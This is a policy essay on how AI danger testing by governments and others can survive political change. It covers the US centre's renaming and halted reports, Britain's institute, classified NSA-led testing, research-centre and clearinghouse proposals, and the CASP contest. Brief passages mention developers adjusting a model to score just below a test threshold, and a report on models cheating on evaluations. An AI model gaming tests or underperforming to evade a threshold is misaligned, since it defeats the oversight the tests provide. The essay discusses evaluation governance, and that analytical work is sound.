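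Testers normally keep test items secret but publish the rules. In 2004, NIST withheld its speech recordings until the test but published the whole plan for scoring them. The government could likewise publish who runs the cyber tests, how a developer can challenge a result, and what happens after a failure. It might have to keep the exact threshold secret, since a developer could otherwise adjust a model to score just below it. Without published rules, outsiders can't check whether the government treats two companies alike.

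### A new name and no permanent director

The centre's leadership also changed over the same months. Khanna (2026) writes that Collin Burns, an AI researcher, was ousted in April after four days as its leader, and that many people blamed this on the administration's hostility toward Burns's former employer. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026). The head of NIST then became acting director.

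In the autumn the government replaced "artificial intelligence" with Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The centre became CAISSI, and NIST renamed its general AI page, which dates from 2017, *Super intelligence*. Trump also named four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. The force has no legal authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

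Meanwhile, control of the centre was moving toward the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that in about April Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary.

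The Associated Press then reported that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics feared that the White House might change or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

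The White House did not answer the agency's questions about the centre. It said instead that Trump had formally established the Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned his science advisers to report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership.

There is no public evidence that anyone altered a finding. But while the centre publishes nothing, outsiders could not tell if someone had. An informal arrangement may also leave no record of who asked for a change.

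### What survived in Washington

The table follows the main parts of the centre's work through the two new names and the halt between them.

| Part of the work | After June 2025 | After the halt of June 2026 | After the new name in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing of companies' models | Continued | Continued, alongside the classified framework | Continued |
| Public reports on models | Continued, with a focus on Chinese models | Stopped | Had not resumed by November 8 |
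| Chemistry benchmark with the company Scale | In development | In development | Published by Scale in October |
| Permanent director | Position unsettled | Fall resigned in July | None |
| Private test items and records | Not public | Not public | Not public |

The chemistry benchmark, DualChem, ran longer without interruption than any other project whose history is public. Scale and the institute announced their research agreement in February 2025, when the institute still had its original name, and Scale published the result on October 28, 2026, when the institute had its third. FedScoop reports that the government chose the subject and that Scale keeps the data hidden from developers.

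DualChem has 600 questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%. Models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous. Refusals did not become more common as the risk rose and the benefit fell, although Scale's researchers had expected them to.

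The project probably survived partly because it had a written agreement and a partner outside the government that could publish. But that partner, Scale, has its own interests. Meta, which develops AI models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025, and a company can also end a project that no longer serves its business.

NIST's more ordinary work also continued. In July, a month after the halt, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation. That program doesn't test dangerous abilities, so the White House had less reason to intervene.

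Nobody outside the government can tell whether the centre has kept its private test questions, exact setups and records of old runs. If it has, a later government could publish the missing results and continue the comparisons. But if the departing staff were the only people who knew how to repeat the tests, a later government could not recover those tests even with a generous new budget.

### Why did Britain's institute do better?

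Britain's institute has also changed its name and served different governments. It grew out of a taskforce that the Conservative government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million. Labour won the July 2024 election and kept the institute. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute.

The institute's purpose narrowed when its name changed. It would focus on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. The institute dropped some subjects but kept its main danger tests.

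The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, follows a trend through both the election and the renaming. It estimates that models' success on computer-security tasks suitable for an apprentice rose from about 10% in early 2024 to 50% in 2025. Better testing tools may account for some of the rise. Still, the American centre has published no comparable series, and the British institute has since reported on cheating, open-weight models and the GPT-6 models.

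Money is a likely explanation for the difference. The American centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press. A larger institute can lose several people and still have staff who know how to repeat its tests. The law cannot explain the difference. The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers can redirect it without a vote in Parliament, and it can't compel a company to provide a model.

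Politics probably mattered as well. Labour accepted a Conservative project, while Trump had campaigned against Biden's approach to AI. Most frontier developers are American, so the US government also has more reason than the British government to worry about how a bad test result would affect its own companies. The British institute's record is encouraging, but ministers have not yet had to choose between it and a powerful domestic developer.

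### Leaving the tests with the security agencies

One answer is to give the tests to security agencies, which already handle secrets. The NSA's role in the June order is an example. These agencies know which attacks would do the most damage, can use classified information to write questions, and have secure places to run a model. A government is also more likely to act quickly on a warning from its own intelligence staff.

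The NSA helps set the standard and then decides whether a model meets it. Nobody outside the agency can correct an error in either step. The agency also breaks into foreign networks, so it may want early access to a model for reasons other than safety.

In October 2026 Mingyan (Iris) Liu, a fellow at the Federation of American Scientists, proposed separating the testing from the decision. The federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) would give the testing to federally funded research centres, which are nonprofit institutions that work mainly for a government sponsor, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their contracts limit outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money.

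Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, which also contains the proposal, sets out the steps:

1. The agencies in the June order write the classified benchmarks, as they do now.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Defense Department assigns a research centre to test it.
3. The centre runs the tests on isolated computers and keeps the full records and versions of the code.
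4. It sends its sponsor a classified report on the methods and results. For each standard, the verdict is that the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or is "undetermined".
5. The director of the NSA decides whether the model is a covered frontier model.

The model for this is FedRAMP, the government's system for approving cloud services. Independent assessors check a service's security, but a federal official decides whether to accept the risk.

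Keeping the records and code would be especially useful to a long-term steward. NIST could correct a change in its BLEU scoring only because it still had the old translations. The third verdict, undetermined, is sensible too, though the proposal lets the NSA's director decide what it means for the developer.

Liu estimates that 15 to 30 evaluations a year would take 38 to 58 staff-years, including work on secure computers and reports. That is at most 1% of the 6,053 staff-years that Congress allows the Defense Department to buy from such centres. The evaluations alone would take 20 to 30 staff-years, or roughly one each, so a centre would need about a dozen people working full time to finish one within the order's 30 days.

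The first year would cost $30 million to $75 million and later years $20 million to $50 million. Even $20 million is twice CAISSI's budget. Liu cites that budget and CAISSI's position outside the national security agencies among the reasons for not choosing it. If the money isn't available, the Defense Department could start with a one-year pilot, which would show whether the arrangement works but not whether the tests stay comparable.

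The second part of the proposal concerns the trusted partners who get early access to powerful models. The order does not define who qualifies, so the government could favour companies it already knows. Liu wants NIST to publish criteria after a period for comments. A partner would need:

- a specific role in protecting critical infrastructure;
- enough security to protect its access to the model;
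- a public benefit in proportion to its commercial advantage;
- records of how it uses the model.

A company could have a commercial relationship with the developer, but could not be chosen because of it. Writing the criteria would cost about $2.5 million, and updating them would cost less than $1 million a year. The case for publishing them rests on the experience of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which started a partnership with industry in 2021 without clear rules for membership. CISA filled its first group largely with big cloud and security companies, and its own advisers later said it should explain how to join.

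Liu's plan would make mistakes less likely and make it harder for a developer to influence its tester, but it would do much less to protect the tests from a government. The research centres depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and their reports would be secret. Liu concedes that the centres are "not perfectly insulated" but considers them a significant improvement on the present arrangement. That judgment seems right, though the public would still have to trust results it could not check.

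Some senators also want to end voluntary participation. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would require the most powerful developers to submit models to the Department of Energy before release, with daily fines for those that refuse. This would keep companies from staying away, but it would also raise the stakes of every result and increase the pressure on whoever runs the tests.

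### Could a testing agency work like a statistical office?

Statistical offices announce their publication dates in advance, so people notice if the US Bureau of Labor Statistics fails to release its monthly jobs report. A testing agency could similarly commit to publishing a basic result for every major model within, say, 60 days of its release. Officials could still keep dangerous details in a classified annex, but they could not stop publishing results without people noticing.

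Such rules do not protect the person in charge, as the dismissal of that bureau's commissioner in 2025 showed. Recent court decisions may make protection harder still. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that two Supreme Court cases have weakened independent agencies. *Loper Bright* reduced the weight that judges give to an agency's reading of the law, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission.

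A specific legal duty to publish might hold up better, as such duties did for some education surveys. Congress has shown some interest in AI testing. In February 2026, two Republicans and two Democrats introduced a US Senate bill that would establish AI standards and evaluation tools. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that a draft House bill would authorise $100 million for the centre, but a procedural rule blocked an attempt in June to add similar funding to another bill.

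Other proposals would enlarge the centre or put a new institution beside it. IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* summarises a plan for a "CAISI+" with its own secure computers, which would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and then $67 million to $155 million a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* instead proposes a federally funded research centre for the Commerce Department, partly because it could compete with industry for staff. More money would help keep experienced people, but it would not have prevented the halt in June, because the centre stopped publishing on instructions.

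### Industry consortia and nonprofit evaluators

An industry consortium can outlast a government because it doesn't depend on one. Developers also know how their models fail and can share the cost of a test that none would build alone. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, runs AILuminate, a test that grades language models on how often they give harmful answers. It keeps the official prompts hidden and gives developers separate ones for practice.

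MLCommons has a conflict of interest because members such as Google and Microsoft make models that it grades. Members share an interest in avoiding a test that embarrasses all of them, and the most important members can threaten to leave. A consortium is therefore a poor place for the only test that could delay a member's release, though it is probably a good place for a shared scoring method.

Nonprofit evaluators don't sell models, and they can criticise both companies and governments. METR has published doubts about its own tests and about developers' claims. But it had only ten business days with Opus 5.5, and a developer that dislikes an evaluator can offer less access next time.

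Funding is also a problem. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls current funding brittle, because many evaluators are small and can easily become dependent on the companies they assess. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, started a nonprofit called AVERI to promote outside audits and set standards for them. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted to employ 14 people for two years. Even the full amount, about $460,000 per person per year, would cover only a short part of an evaluation suite's life.

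The Federation's September 2026 plan for a clearinghouse is meant to end this dependence. A federal body would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that choose to join, and assign an auditor to each job. Developers would pay for audits without choosing the auditors, so auditors would have less reason to please them. The plan's weak points are that joining is optional and that a hostile government could still pressure the clearinghouse.

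### A contest that belongs to its community

Protein scientists have run their own tests, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), since 1994. Every two years, research groups predict the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences. Laboratories about to publish a protein's structure give the organisers its sequence first. Groups submit their predictions before the structure is public, and independent assessors judge them without knowing who made each one.

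The answers are easy to protect because at first only the laboratory has them, and sometimes nobody does. After the contest, the structures and predictions become public, so other researchers can check the scoring.

CASP's best-known measure runs from 0 to 100. Software lays the predicted structure over the real one and calculates the percentage of the protein's building blocks that lie within one, two, four and eight ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of the four percentages, so a prediction with 50, 70, 90 and 100 per cent scores 77.5.

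New proteins differ in difficulty from the old ones, so the organisers have to adjust for that when they compare years. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of about 92, close to the accuracy of laboratory methods, an improvement too large for any such adjustment to hide. The result was easy to believe because the contest had already recorded more than two decades of slow progress. The organisers then gave more attention to harder problems, such as groups of proteins that fit together.

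Despite its reputation, CASP nearly ended in the summer of 2025 because its grant from the US National Institutes of Health was running out without a renewal. AlphaFold's developers had shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. The contest had a worldwide community, and volunteers supplied much of the science, but it still needed paid staff to collect the predictions and maintain the data, and it depended heavily on one government's grant.

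A community could run some safety tests in the same way, particularly for cheating or for methods of scoring, but it could not safely send new weapons questions to dozens of research groups. Proteins with unknown shapes also keep turning up in nature, whereas somebody has to write each new danger test and keep its answers secret.

### Sharing the tests between countries

An international network could protect a test from a political change in any one country. If institutes in three countries held the same items, code and past results, two could keep running the test if the third stopped. They could also check each other's work, as the American and British institutes did when they tested the same models in 2024.

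The closest existing example is the International Network. Both institutes belong to it, and its members have run joint exercises. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that national institutes also work together on the risks of automated AI research and on ways to verify what other countries are doing.

But the network does not own a common set of danger tests, and governments are least willing to share the items that matter most. It may be illegal to send a classified question about nuclear weapons abroad, even to an ally. Each extra copy also increases the risk of a leak. Members could share less sensitive items, the scoring software and past results, and keep the rest at home.

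Whoever holds the tests would still need access to the models. In the autumn of 2026, the public could read a British government institute's account of how GPT-6.2 Astra performed in a simulated cyberattack. The model's developer, OpenAI, is American and had cooperated voluntarily. If OpenAI withdrew its cooperation, or the US government restricted foreign testing of American models, the institute could be left with well-maintained tests and no new closed American models to run them on.
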